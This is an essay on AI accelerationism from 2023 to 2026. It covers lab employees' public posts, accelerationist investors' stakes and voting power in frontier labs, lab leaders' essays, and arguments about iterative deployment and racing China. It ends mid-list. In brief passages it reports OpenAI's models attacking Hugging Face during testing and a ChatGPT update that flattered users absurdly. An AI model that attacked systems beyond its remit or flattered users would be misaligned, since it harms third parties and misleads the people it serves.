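Silence is especially hard to interpret at OpenAI because the non-disparagement agreements that Vox exposed also forbade people to reveal that they had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong in May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and only five had publicly reported being released from them.

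### What employers allow

No frontier lab appears to have published detailed rules on what its staff may post. The closest thing at OpenAI is its Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) made public in January and presented as protecting employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, among the violations that staff can report.

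Confidentiality rules like these help explain why excited employees write so vaguely. An employee may lose their job for naming a problem that an unreleased model has just solved, but telling people to enjoy the quiet while it lasts reveals no confidential detail. Confidentiality also makes hints hard to challenge, because the writer can always say that the evidence is secret.

### Plainer posts by 2026

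Resignation posts were among the first to drop the irony. Leike's thread in May 2024 was blunt. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" on X (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026 followed the same pattern. Such posts are better evidence than jokes because the writers have given up a salary and usually some future shares. But a resignation post can also launch a second career, so the writers are not free of self-interest. Adler went on to work with one of the groups behind the statement of July 2026, in which more than a thousand lab employees asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI.

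By then people who were staying at the labs had also begun to write plainly about their concerns. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, asked whether things were moving too fast. Mo Bavarian, who had spent years making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote that he used to consider alignment work premature and now thought it "the most critical thing facing us". Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, joked that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

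An OpenAI employee who posts as "viemccoy" also signed the open letter, and knew this would not please everyone, "particularly my accelerationist followers". The blogger thezvi reproduces the post in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Viemccoy told those followers that they were on the same side against death and disease and promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent, but still argued that coordination could make an enormous difference to the worst risks. The post is fairly strong evidence of sincerity because it was likely to annoy viemccoy's own audience. Viemccoy's position fits neither "e/acc" nor "decel", since it combines hope for a pantheon of superintelligences with a desire for people to be able to slow their arrival.

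Roon's signature appears as "roon" on a formal request to the US government, near the name of OpenAI's chief scientist. He explained that he had used his real name, but the organisers decided that the pseudonym was "cooler". More people would probably recognise it. He had spent years writing under that pseudonym in a way that made it hard to tell when he was serious.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, welcomed Bavarian's change of mind in August 2026. But he estimated that only about 20 of the company's more than 1,000 researchers were working on alignment and control for AI that improves itself. He did not expect the number to rise much unless researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet".

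## 2023 to 2026: what accelerationist investors own in the labs and what it gives them

Staff who dislike a lab's pace can argue or resign, while investors can refuse to give the lab more money. Several venture capitalists who supported e/acc in 2023 own shares in frontier labs, so one might suspect them of using those shares to speed the labs up. Owning shares does not by itself show accelerationist belief, since pension funds buy AI shares too.

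### Investors who have declared a view

Marc Andreessen is the clearest example of an accelerationist investor. He wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His partners at a16z sound milder. Katherine Boyle, who helps run the firm's fund for defence and industrial companies, wrote that "the only way to reverse the course of stagnation" was for technologists to build companies in the national interest (quoted by doc.surf). When the firm raised over $15 billion in January 2026, Andreessen's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, wrote in *Why Are We Here?* (2026) that the best thing a society can do for people is "to give them a chance". On this evidence Boyle and Horowitz are techno-optimists, but neither was writing about how fast AI should be developed.

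Garry Tan of Y Combinator endorsed accelerationism by putting "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. The label was his own, not Y Combinator's.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded Founders Fund, has complained for years that progress outside computing has stalled. The firm's manifesto included the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Thiel told The New York Times in June 2025 that people should keep trying AI because "the alternative is just total stagnation". In private lectures that The Washington Post reported on that October, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". But he also told the Times that AI might matter about as much as the internet did, a much more modest view than e/acc's idea of a machine god. He seems to support AI more out of fear of stagnation than out of belief in the technology.

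Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 and wrote that it could have "set back the world's path to the tremendous benefits" of AI. But he disagrees with Andreessen about open models. In March 2024 Khosla asked him on X, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", and Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying for a ban. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he thought he "was born to realize ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. When SoftBank agreed to back OpenAI heavily the next year, he called AI "a defining force shaping humanity's future", according to Fortune (2025).

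Andreessen and Tan have explicitly endorsed accelerationism. Thiel, Khosla and Son are strong techno-optimists who want AI built, and Son also wants superintelligence. Other large investors, such as Thrive Capital and Valor Equity Partners, appear not to have published similar views.

### What they own

Private companies usually announce the size of a funding round and some of the investors, but not what each one paid. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in spring 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026) lists a16z among the firms that led it, while Verdict lists it as a participant, and neither gives the amount it invested. Even a large investment would have bought a16z only a small share of OpenAI, about 0.06% for $500 million or 0.6% for $5 billion.

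Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI dates from 2016, when the accelerator's research arm provided seed money. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, put the stake at about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion, citing one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. He raised it because The New Yorker had quoted Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, on Altman's trustworthiness without disclosing the stake. Khosla Ventures put $50 million into OpenAI's first for-profit round in 2019. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that a16z and Founders Fund were buying OpenAI shares.

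xAI's investors became shareholders in a rocket company in February 2026, when SpaceX acquired xAI. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* names a16z and Founders Fund among SpaceX's top investors. Evidence on the smaller labs comes partly from weaker sources. ChainCatcher includes Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, among a16z's investments, and the company itself named the firm in 2024. Failory, a site about start-ups, lists a16z as a backer of the French lab Mistral and of Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after she left OpenAI. According to *The Browser Revolutionary Turned AI Kingmaker* (2025), a16z led Mistral's €385 million round.

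| Lab | Investor | Round and date | Investor's own amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Khosla Ventures | First for-profit round, 2019 | $50 million | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Y Combinator | Seed money, 2016 | Undisclosed; stake reportedly about 0.6% | Gruber |
| OpenAI | a16z | Share purchase, 2023 | Undisclosed | TechCrunch |
| OpenAI | a16z | $122 billion round, 2026 | Undisclosed | eWeek, Verdict |
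| OpenAI | Founders Fund | Share purchase, 2023 | Undisclosed | TechCrunch |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | $40 billion round, 2025 | Up to $30 billion | Fortune |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | $122 billion round, 2026 | $30 billion | eWeek |
| SpaceXAI | a16z | xAI rounds, 2024, now SpaceX shares | Undisclosed | xAI's announcements, Morningstar |
| SpaceXAI | Founders Fund | SpaceX shares from before the merger | Undisclosed | Morningstar |
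| Anthropic | Founders Fund | $30 billion round, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic | a16z, Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator, SoftBank | No confirmed stake | None confirmed | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | a16z | $1 billion round, September 2024 | Undisclosed | Company's announcement, ChainCatcher |
| Thinking Machines | a16z | $2 billion round, July 2025 | Undisclosed | Company's announcement, Failory |
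| Mistral | a16z | €385 million round, December 2023 | Undisclosed | *The Browser Revolutionary Turned AI Kingmaker* |
| Meta | Marc Andreessen | Director since 2008 | Under 1% of shares | Meta's filings |

Some of a16z's largest gains came from companies that use or resell the labs' models. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Together the deals were worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. An investor in the labs' customers wants strong models soon and at low prices, whoever makes them. That interest fits Andreessen's politics at least as well as a small stake in OpenAI does.

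### How many votes a 7% stake buys

Before its shares went on sale in June 2026, SpaceX had to publish ownership figures of a kind that private labs do not disclose. Its *S-1/A*, a registration document for American regulators, lists its main shareholders. The largest outside holder listed is Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director who founded Valor. He has not declared himself an accelerationist, but his position shows what an outside investor can expect.

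Valor's funds held 503 million of the 6.93 billion Class A shares, or 7.3%, which carry one vote each. Elon Musk held nearly all of the 5.60 billion Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Valor therefore owned about 4% of all the shares but had 0.8% of the 62.96 billion votes. Musk had 85.1% of the votes, counting options he could soon exercise.

If every Class A shareholder except Musk had voted together, they would have had less than 10% of the votes. An investor would have needed to buy about 45% of the Class A shares to get 5% of the votes. Musk's position is even safer because only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which overseers of large investment funds wrote that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose the job only by voting against himself.

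Neither a16z nor Founders Fund appears in the list, which covers directors and holders of more than 5% of a class of shares. That suggests they own less than Valor does, though Google, a large early investor, does not appear either.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep investors from controlling them in different ways. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, although Microsoft ended up with a larger stake than the foundation after the 2025 reorganisation. After Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A company owned by Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the votes, and a trust whose members hold no Anthropic stock elects most of the board.

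### From shares to decisions

Directors, unlike small shareholders, hear about plans before they are final and can question them. Andreessen appears to be the only one of the five declared investors on the board of a frontier lab, Meta. The best record of how he used the seat does not concern AI. In 2016 he sat on a committee of directors that was supposed to negotiate with Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of other shareholders, over a plan to let Zuckerberg give away shares without losing control of the company. Court papers showed that he helped Zuckerberg during one of the committee's calls by texting him advice, including "This line of argument is not helping". The company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial.

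Zuckerberg was not among the lab heads who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Nothing on record shows that Andreessen persuaded him not to, and Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta and his own reasons to chase competitors.

Tan talked with OpenAI's directors early in 2024 about joining the board, according to The Information, which cited a person who had spoken to board members. The talks were preliminary and he did not join, but they show that after Altman's return the directors were willing to consider someone from venture capital with "e/acc" in his profile. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, joined Mistral's board after the firm invested, but no public record connects him to a change in how fast the lab worked.

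Investors have more power when a lab needs money they have not yet paid. SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI is the best-documented example. Fortune reported, citing a person with knowledge of the deal, that SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished reorganising by the end of the year. Investors wanted the reorganisation because OpenAI had capped their profits. Muppidi explains in *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* that the old structure limited the gains of early backers such as Khosla Ventures and would have kept newer ones, including Thrive and SoftBank, from large gains. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so Khosla's $50 million could have returned at most $5 billion.

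OpenAI finished the reorganisation in October 2025, two months before the deadline. SoftBank's condition surely gave it a reason to hurry, since $10 billion was at stake, but OpenAI's managers already wanted to raise money without the cap. SoftBank also did not get to decide the result. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys-general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up the idea of freeing its business from the nonprofit's control. The condition concerned who would profit from OpenAI and did not require the company to release anything sooner, although investors with uncapped profits have more to gain from fast growth than investors with capped ones.

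Some investors' money goes directly to staff through share sales. Late in 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.5 billion of shares from OpenAI employees, and it was among the buyers in a $6.6 billion sale a year later. The prospect of a sale can make employees loyal, because a scandal could disrupt it. Once they have sold, they lose less by resigning or speaking out. The closest thing to a documented effect is the revolt of November 2023, when a pending sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back. But the buyers did not arrange the revolt, and those who later explained why they signed the staff letter talked about the company's survival.

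Investors also help companies hire. According to *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026), a16z offers founders its network and expertise as well as capital, and runs programmes for young engineers. It also helps its portfolio companies with recruiting and marketing, according to the newsletter AI Funding. For a frontier lab, the bigger effect is probably that its best researchers know someone will fund them if they leave. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024, and a16z backed both of their new companies. A lab that expects to lose people this way may pay them more or give them the projects they want. No one has shown that this pressure made a lab go faster, and Sutskever's new company was not trying to sell products quickly.

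The influence of the firm's podcasts and media arm is the hardest to assess. An engineer at a lab could listen to Andreessen, agree with him, and argue for an earlier launch without any outsider learning of it. There is no evidence that the podcasts or media arm influenced any particular decision. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for a campaign group, reports that the firm has also spent tens of millions of dollars on politics, but that spending is aimed at lawmakers.

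No cases are documented, but some may have occurred, since investors and founders mostly talk in private. Still, Musk's lawsuit brought years of OpenAI's internal messages into court in 2026, and Microsoft, which has no accelerationist creed, was the investor that featured most in the account of Altman's return.

### Cautious labs with accelerationist shareholders

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace for the strongest models. Berkowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that Altman had decided not to take his company public that year. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Andreessen's firm had money in two of the four labs, and Founders Fund in three.

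Investors usually don't want a public share sale postponed, because it is their easiest chance to sell. The accelerationists among them evidently could not prevent the delay, or did not care enough to try. The delay hurt them less than it might seem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*, that Thrive was already selling part of its OpenAI stake privately.

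Accelerationist investors may have backed cautious labs because they put profit before ideas, or because they did not expect the caution to last. A fund manager who believes in acceleration also owes returns to the fund's investors, and refusing to buy into Anthropic would have been expensive. Thiel's firm invested in Anthropic in February 2026, when it was already among the leading labs. Anthropic had reached that position without any confirmed money from the five declared accelerationist investors, so a lab can move very fast without accelerationist backing.

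Much of the money came from cloud and chip companies instead. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes their stakes as hedges against the failure of their own AI work. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies held stakes worth over $300 billion at the price of the November share sale. Amazon had lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 in return for notes it could exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). The public paid $83 a share. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, which carry no votes. Most of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing power, or supply the firms that do.

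These companies can want growth without being accelerationist, and some have written it into contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in 2026 but began with $15 billion, and the companies made the rest conditional, Verdict reported. A revenue target does not force a lab to skip a safety test, but it makes a three-month delay more expensive, whether or not the lab's managers have heard of e/acc.

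Debts and leases put the same pressure on a lab, even when shareholders demand nothing. Subsidiaries of xAI agreed to pay Valor about $20 billion over three leases on computing equipment, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's 0.8% of the votes is too small to make Musk train a new model, but his company owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines.

Anthropic's commitments are larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in its filing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $42 billion a year. Anthropic can also pay for chips with up to $42 billion in notes from Broadcom, a chip company. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years. Anthropic's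 founders have enough votes to overrule any investor who objects to a slower pace, but they would still have to pay the bills that came due in the meantime.

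## 2024 and 2025: the optimism of the lab leaders

Between September 2024 and July 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published at least one essay about how good advanced AI could be. All three were techno-optimists, but none endorsed e/acc, and they worried about different things.

### Altman expects a smooth curve

Sam Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website in September 2024. He argued that deep learning improves predictably with more computing power and data, and that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which would be between early 2030 and late 2035 if he meant 2,000 to 4,000 days. He expected everyone to have a team of virtual experts, and thought AI would eventually help to fix the climate and discover all of physics. According to VentureBeat, he conceded that it would "not be an entirely positive story". He warned that without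 enough chips, AI would be scarce, people would fight wars over it, and mostly the rich would use it.

OpenAI was reportedly raising more than $6 billion at the time, and some readers saw the essay as part of its pitch to investors. The essay probably helped with fundraising, but Altman had been predicting superhuman AI since before OpenAI existed.

Altman made the economic case in *Three Observations* in February 2025. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, compared with fourfold for chips under Moore's law. He also wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up might cost ten times as much as the last. Investing in the next step then makes sense only if it is also worth at least ten times as much. Altman asserted that the value of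 intelligence does rise that steeply, and so saw no reason for investment to stop growing. Only future customers can show whether this claim, which he called an observation, is true.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development, had started. He thought people would hardly notice, because "wonders become routine". He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. His 2026 forecast held up well, since OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics that August.

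Altman's plan had two steps: solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. Putting safety before access separates him from e/acc, but he did not say what OpenAI should do if superintelligence were ready before alignment was solved. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi complained that the first step was a goal and not a plan. He also saw a conflict between the steps, because an AI that gives each user a lot of freedom may not do what people collectively want. Altman also claimed that people can adapt to almost anything, and thezvi replied that they can't adapt to something that kills them.

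In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quotes him calling the moment "hugely positive" and some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". Elon Musk posted the same claim about the singularity. For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed. He pointed out that the models had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

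Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", meant an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technology. Sam Altman means something gradual, and by his definition almost any new ability can count as its arrival. In December 2026 he told the a16z podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although he had announced its arrival five months before. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported the remark without mentioning the earlier announcement.

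### Amodei's compressed century

AI had transformed mathematics by then, but it had done much less for medicine. Dario Amodei had offered an explanation for this kind of gap in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrowed the idea of a limiting factor from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a science that has run out of something other than ideas gains little from more intelligence. He listed five things that can run short:

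1. **Speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals age at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
2. **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. **Predictability.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb forecaster can see only slightly further ahead.
4. **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears hold back things that already work, such as nuclear power.
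5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

He expected intelligence to find ways round some of these over time. The question was how quickly it could do so once "powerful AI" existed. He used that term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

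In biology, Amodei thought ideas were scarcer than people realised. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some come late, as with CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene editor. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. He was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

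The evidence from CRISPR is weaker than it looks, because it depends on hindsight. In the 1980s, biologists knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and an AI would have had to test many of them before it found the useful one. Successful researchers also tend to get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again.

His estimate also depends on how discoveries combine with the rest of medicine. Suppose that major discoveries account for exactly half of progress, and that AI speeds up that half tenfold but not the other half. If the two halves add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is just within his range. But if each discovery has to go through slow testing before it helps anyone, and testing takes up half the time, ten years bring only about 18 years' worth.

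### A trial that intelligence barely shortens

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. According to Sanders, the company plans to study 320 patients over 52 weeks. The AI has finished designing the drug, and most of the remaining time will be spent waiting for the trial to run.

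Suppose untreated patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year and the drug halves that loss. After a year, treated patients are 100 millilitres ahead on average, and a trial of 320 patients is enough to show that the difference is not due to chance. After three months they are only 25 millilitres ahead. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a gap a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many, or about 5,100. Few trials of a rare disease could recruit that many.

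If a trial takes 16 months to recruit patients, 12 to follow the last of them, and three to analyse the results, it takes 31 months in all. A superintelligent AI might find patients twice as fast and finish the analysis in a week, but the trial would still take about 20 months. Even if everything except the follow-up took no time, the trial would last a year, which is 2.6 times as fast and well short of a tenfold speedup. The AI also can't detect a side effect that nobody has suffered yet. If 160 people take the drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be almost 2%.

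Intelligence can help more by producing a better drug. If rentosertib stopped the loss of lung capacity completely, treated patients would be 100 millilitres ahead after six months, and the same trial could end in half the time. Amodei makes the same point, blaming much of the delay on drugs that barely work. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. He estimates that a good drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

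Amodei accepts that some delay will always remain, but thinks it matters little if thousands of projects run in parallel. That depends on how many projects must wait for the results of others. If a round of experiments takes a year, only ten rounds can follow one another in a decade, however many geniuses are available. At that pace, a century of medical progress fits into a decade only if its longest chain of dependent discoveries has at most about ten steps. Amodei believes that most major discoveries are independent, which is plausible for laboratory tools but much less so for treatments against ageing, where each step could take decades to test.

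The economist Tyler Cowen gave more weight than Amodei did to human failings, institutions and laws in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). If Cowen is right, some of the cures will have to wait for reforms that governments could start without powerful AI. Institutional and legal delays also affect safeguards. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still thought powerful AI could be one or two years away. In a later essay on policy, he worried that it could arrive during the several years Congress may take to pass a law.

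### Zuckerberg, Hassabis and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg was more interested in who would use superintelligence than in what it would discover. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed rivals, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". The vision also suits Meta's business, since he expected people to spend less time on office software and more on creating and connecting, through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells.

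Zuckerberg returned to the theme in August 2026 with a 14-page letter, which Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* describes as arguing that wide distribution safeguards against concentrated power. Critics called it fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). Meta resumed releasing open-weight models at the same time, and Zuckerberg said an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But his voting control lets him choose that board. Wide distribution protects people from a company that keeps AI to itself, but not from a model that pursues its own goals, since everybody would have a copy.

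Demis Hassabis and Musk have mostly set out their views in interviews and posts. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he said that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. He had also told Time in 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". His own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, shows how hard it is to speed up the slow steps of drug development. In January 2025 he hoped to have its first drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, but a year later he had moved the date to the end of 2026.

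Musk said in October 2024 that AI would most likely be great but had a 10 to 20% chance of going bad. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he again said the result would probably be good, and added that even if it were not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Other people who would have to live with a bad result might not feel the same way.

### Fourteen texts by AI executives

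In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to measure how one-sided such writing is. "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is his term for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He looked for essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that 19 selected executives and investors had published since 2017. He ended up with two texts each from seven of them: Altman, Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja. Neither Hassabis nor Musk had written anything eligible.

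He then labelled sentences one by one. Twelve labels mark signs of the doctrine, such as promising a near-utopian future or treating technology as the main driver of progress, and matching labels mark sentences that contradict those signs. Another ten labels record how a writer handles a worry about AI, from admitting it to dismissing it. The strongest signs count double, and he adjusts the totals for text length.

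His first score, adherence, is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. The second, balance, is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. A text with ten points for and five against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33, while one with five for and none against has the same adherence but a balance of 0.

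Most of the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine. Andreessen's two essays were extreme, and his manifesto was the only text that acknowledged no concerns. The other 13 acknowledged risks, but each managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina put *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category, "benign techno-optimism", because Amodei combines enormous hopes with doubts that technology brings progress by itself.

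Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pérez-Urbina describes a general increase in adherence after the launch of ChatGPT, and also polarisation, because the most critical texts date from the same period. There is little evidence for the increase, as only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after it. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven scores would rise about 23% of the time.

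Pérez-Urbina himself also warns that the occasion matters. Amodei's 2023 text was a speech to a government summit on AI safety, and he wrote the 2024 essay specifically about benefits, so the difference doesn't show that he changed his mind. Another reader might also label the sentences differently. Under one rule, proposing a technical solution to a danger counts double in favour of the doctrine, so someone who is frightened of AI and calls for more alignment research could score as an enthusiast. The study describes tone well, but it can't show whether the forecasts are sound or how fast the writers want to go.

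### The case for releasing models early

OpenAI's main public argument for moving quickly was about safety. In February 2023 it set out a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models early so that society and developers learn from use. The policy rests on four premises:

1. Users find faults that testers miss.
2. The faults are small enough to survive, and developers can fix them in time.
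3. Lessons from one model apply to the next.
4. The serious dangers appear after release, and not while the lab is still training or testing.

If all four are true, each release should cause only modest problems that can be fixed quickly. This happened in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. OpenAI's tests had not stopped the update, but users complained and the company withdrew it within days. Later that year, after launching the video app Sora, Altman promised to take feedback and fix missteps very quickly. OpenAI probably learned more about how people use ChatGPT by releasing it than it would have by keeping it in a laboratory. But a fault reaches every user before anyone fixes it, and Altman wrote in 2025 that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people can do a great deal of harm.

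In 2026 the second and fourth premises looked much weaker. In April Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it could help people get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. By June, according to ABC News, it had given some customers an equally powerful model. A company that stages its releases this way can still learn something from use, but it gives up the idea that the public should get each new model early. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could have reported a fault. In June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but that power would not have prevented the attack either.

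OpenAI also argued, as critics of the 2023 pause letter did, that spare chips build up during a pause and make the next model a bigger jump. If a lab's available computing power grows fourfold a year and it makes a new model every year, the computing power used for each model goes from 1 unit to 4, 16 and 64. If the lab instead waits three years and then uses everything it has, the next model jumps from 1 unit to 64 in a single step.

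The arithmetic is right, but the lab could still train the models of 4 and 16 units first. Only competition would push it to skip them, and an agreement to pause could also require it to go step by step afterwards. A pause might also cut the growth in chips to twofold a year, leaving 8 units instead of 64, because labs buy chips with the money that new models bring in. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Each new data centre makes the possible leap after a pause bigger.

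Automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI, is a harder problem for iterative deployment. A lab could use a new model internally to build a better one, and that one to build another, while the public was still using the first. Altman seemed to recognise this in December 2026, when he said he did not have great confidence that a lab could start full self-improvement without something going wrong for people. He therefore wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement could go, and thought them more important than a rule that everybody gets to use a model before the lab uses it for automated research.

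### Where each leader differs from e/acc

These men differ more in their answers to the four questions from the beginning than in their hopes. The table gives the positions they stated between 2023 and December 2026, because some of them changed their minds.

| Leader | How good will it be? | How fast? | May anyone slow it collectively? | Stated reason | Difference from e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
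| Altman | Vast abundance, with some harm | Fast, in steps | No general brake in his 2024 and 2025 essays; yes by late 2026 | Moral and geopolitical | Puts alignment before wide access; now wants limits |
| Amodei | Up to a century of medicine in a decade, if people manage the risks | Near the front, with safety tests | Yes | Moral and geopolitical | Treats the risks as the main obstacle |
| Zuckerberg | Powerful personal AI for everyone | Fast | Did not join the 2026 call to slow down | Moral: individual freedom | Accepts safety criteria; selective about open models |
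| Hassabis | Perhaps an end to disease | More carefully than the market | Yes | Scientific and moral | Rejects haste as a principle |
| Musk | Probably great, with a 10 to 20% chance of going bad | Fast while others race | Yes, since 2023 | Fear of rivals' AI | Wants rules that bind everyone |

In a December 2026 interview, Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but also asked for limits. He said he cared much more about people continuing to thrive and control the future. Zuckerberg is closest to e/acc, since he shares Guillaume Verdon's fear of a single dominant AI and sees wide access as the remedy.

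The "yes" answers committed the leaders to little while nobody was offering a binding agreement. A leader's unilateral actions are a better test, and by that standard Musk looks like an accelerationist for most of the period. He and the others usually explained their actions by saying that a less careful rival would take the lead if they held back. From 2024, they most often named China as that rival.

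## 2024 to 2026: the race with China and the campaign against AI regulation

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had argued that if careful people held back, someone more careless would build AGI first. Accelerationists applied this argument to China, and it became their most useful one in Washington because it also appeals to people who care little about economic growth or medical cures. A senator who distrusts technology companies may still want American ones to stay ahead of China's.

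In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters."

### The argument from rivalry

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever one country decides.
2. Whoever leads will gain decisive military and economic advantages.
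3. A rival would use those advantages worse.
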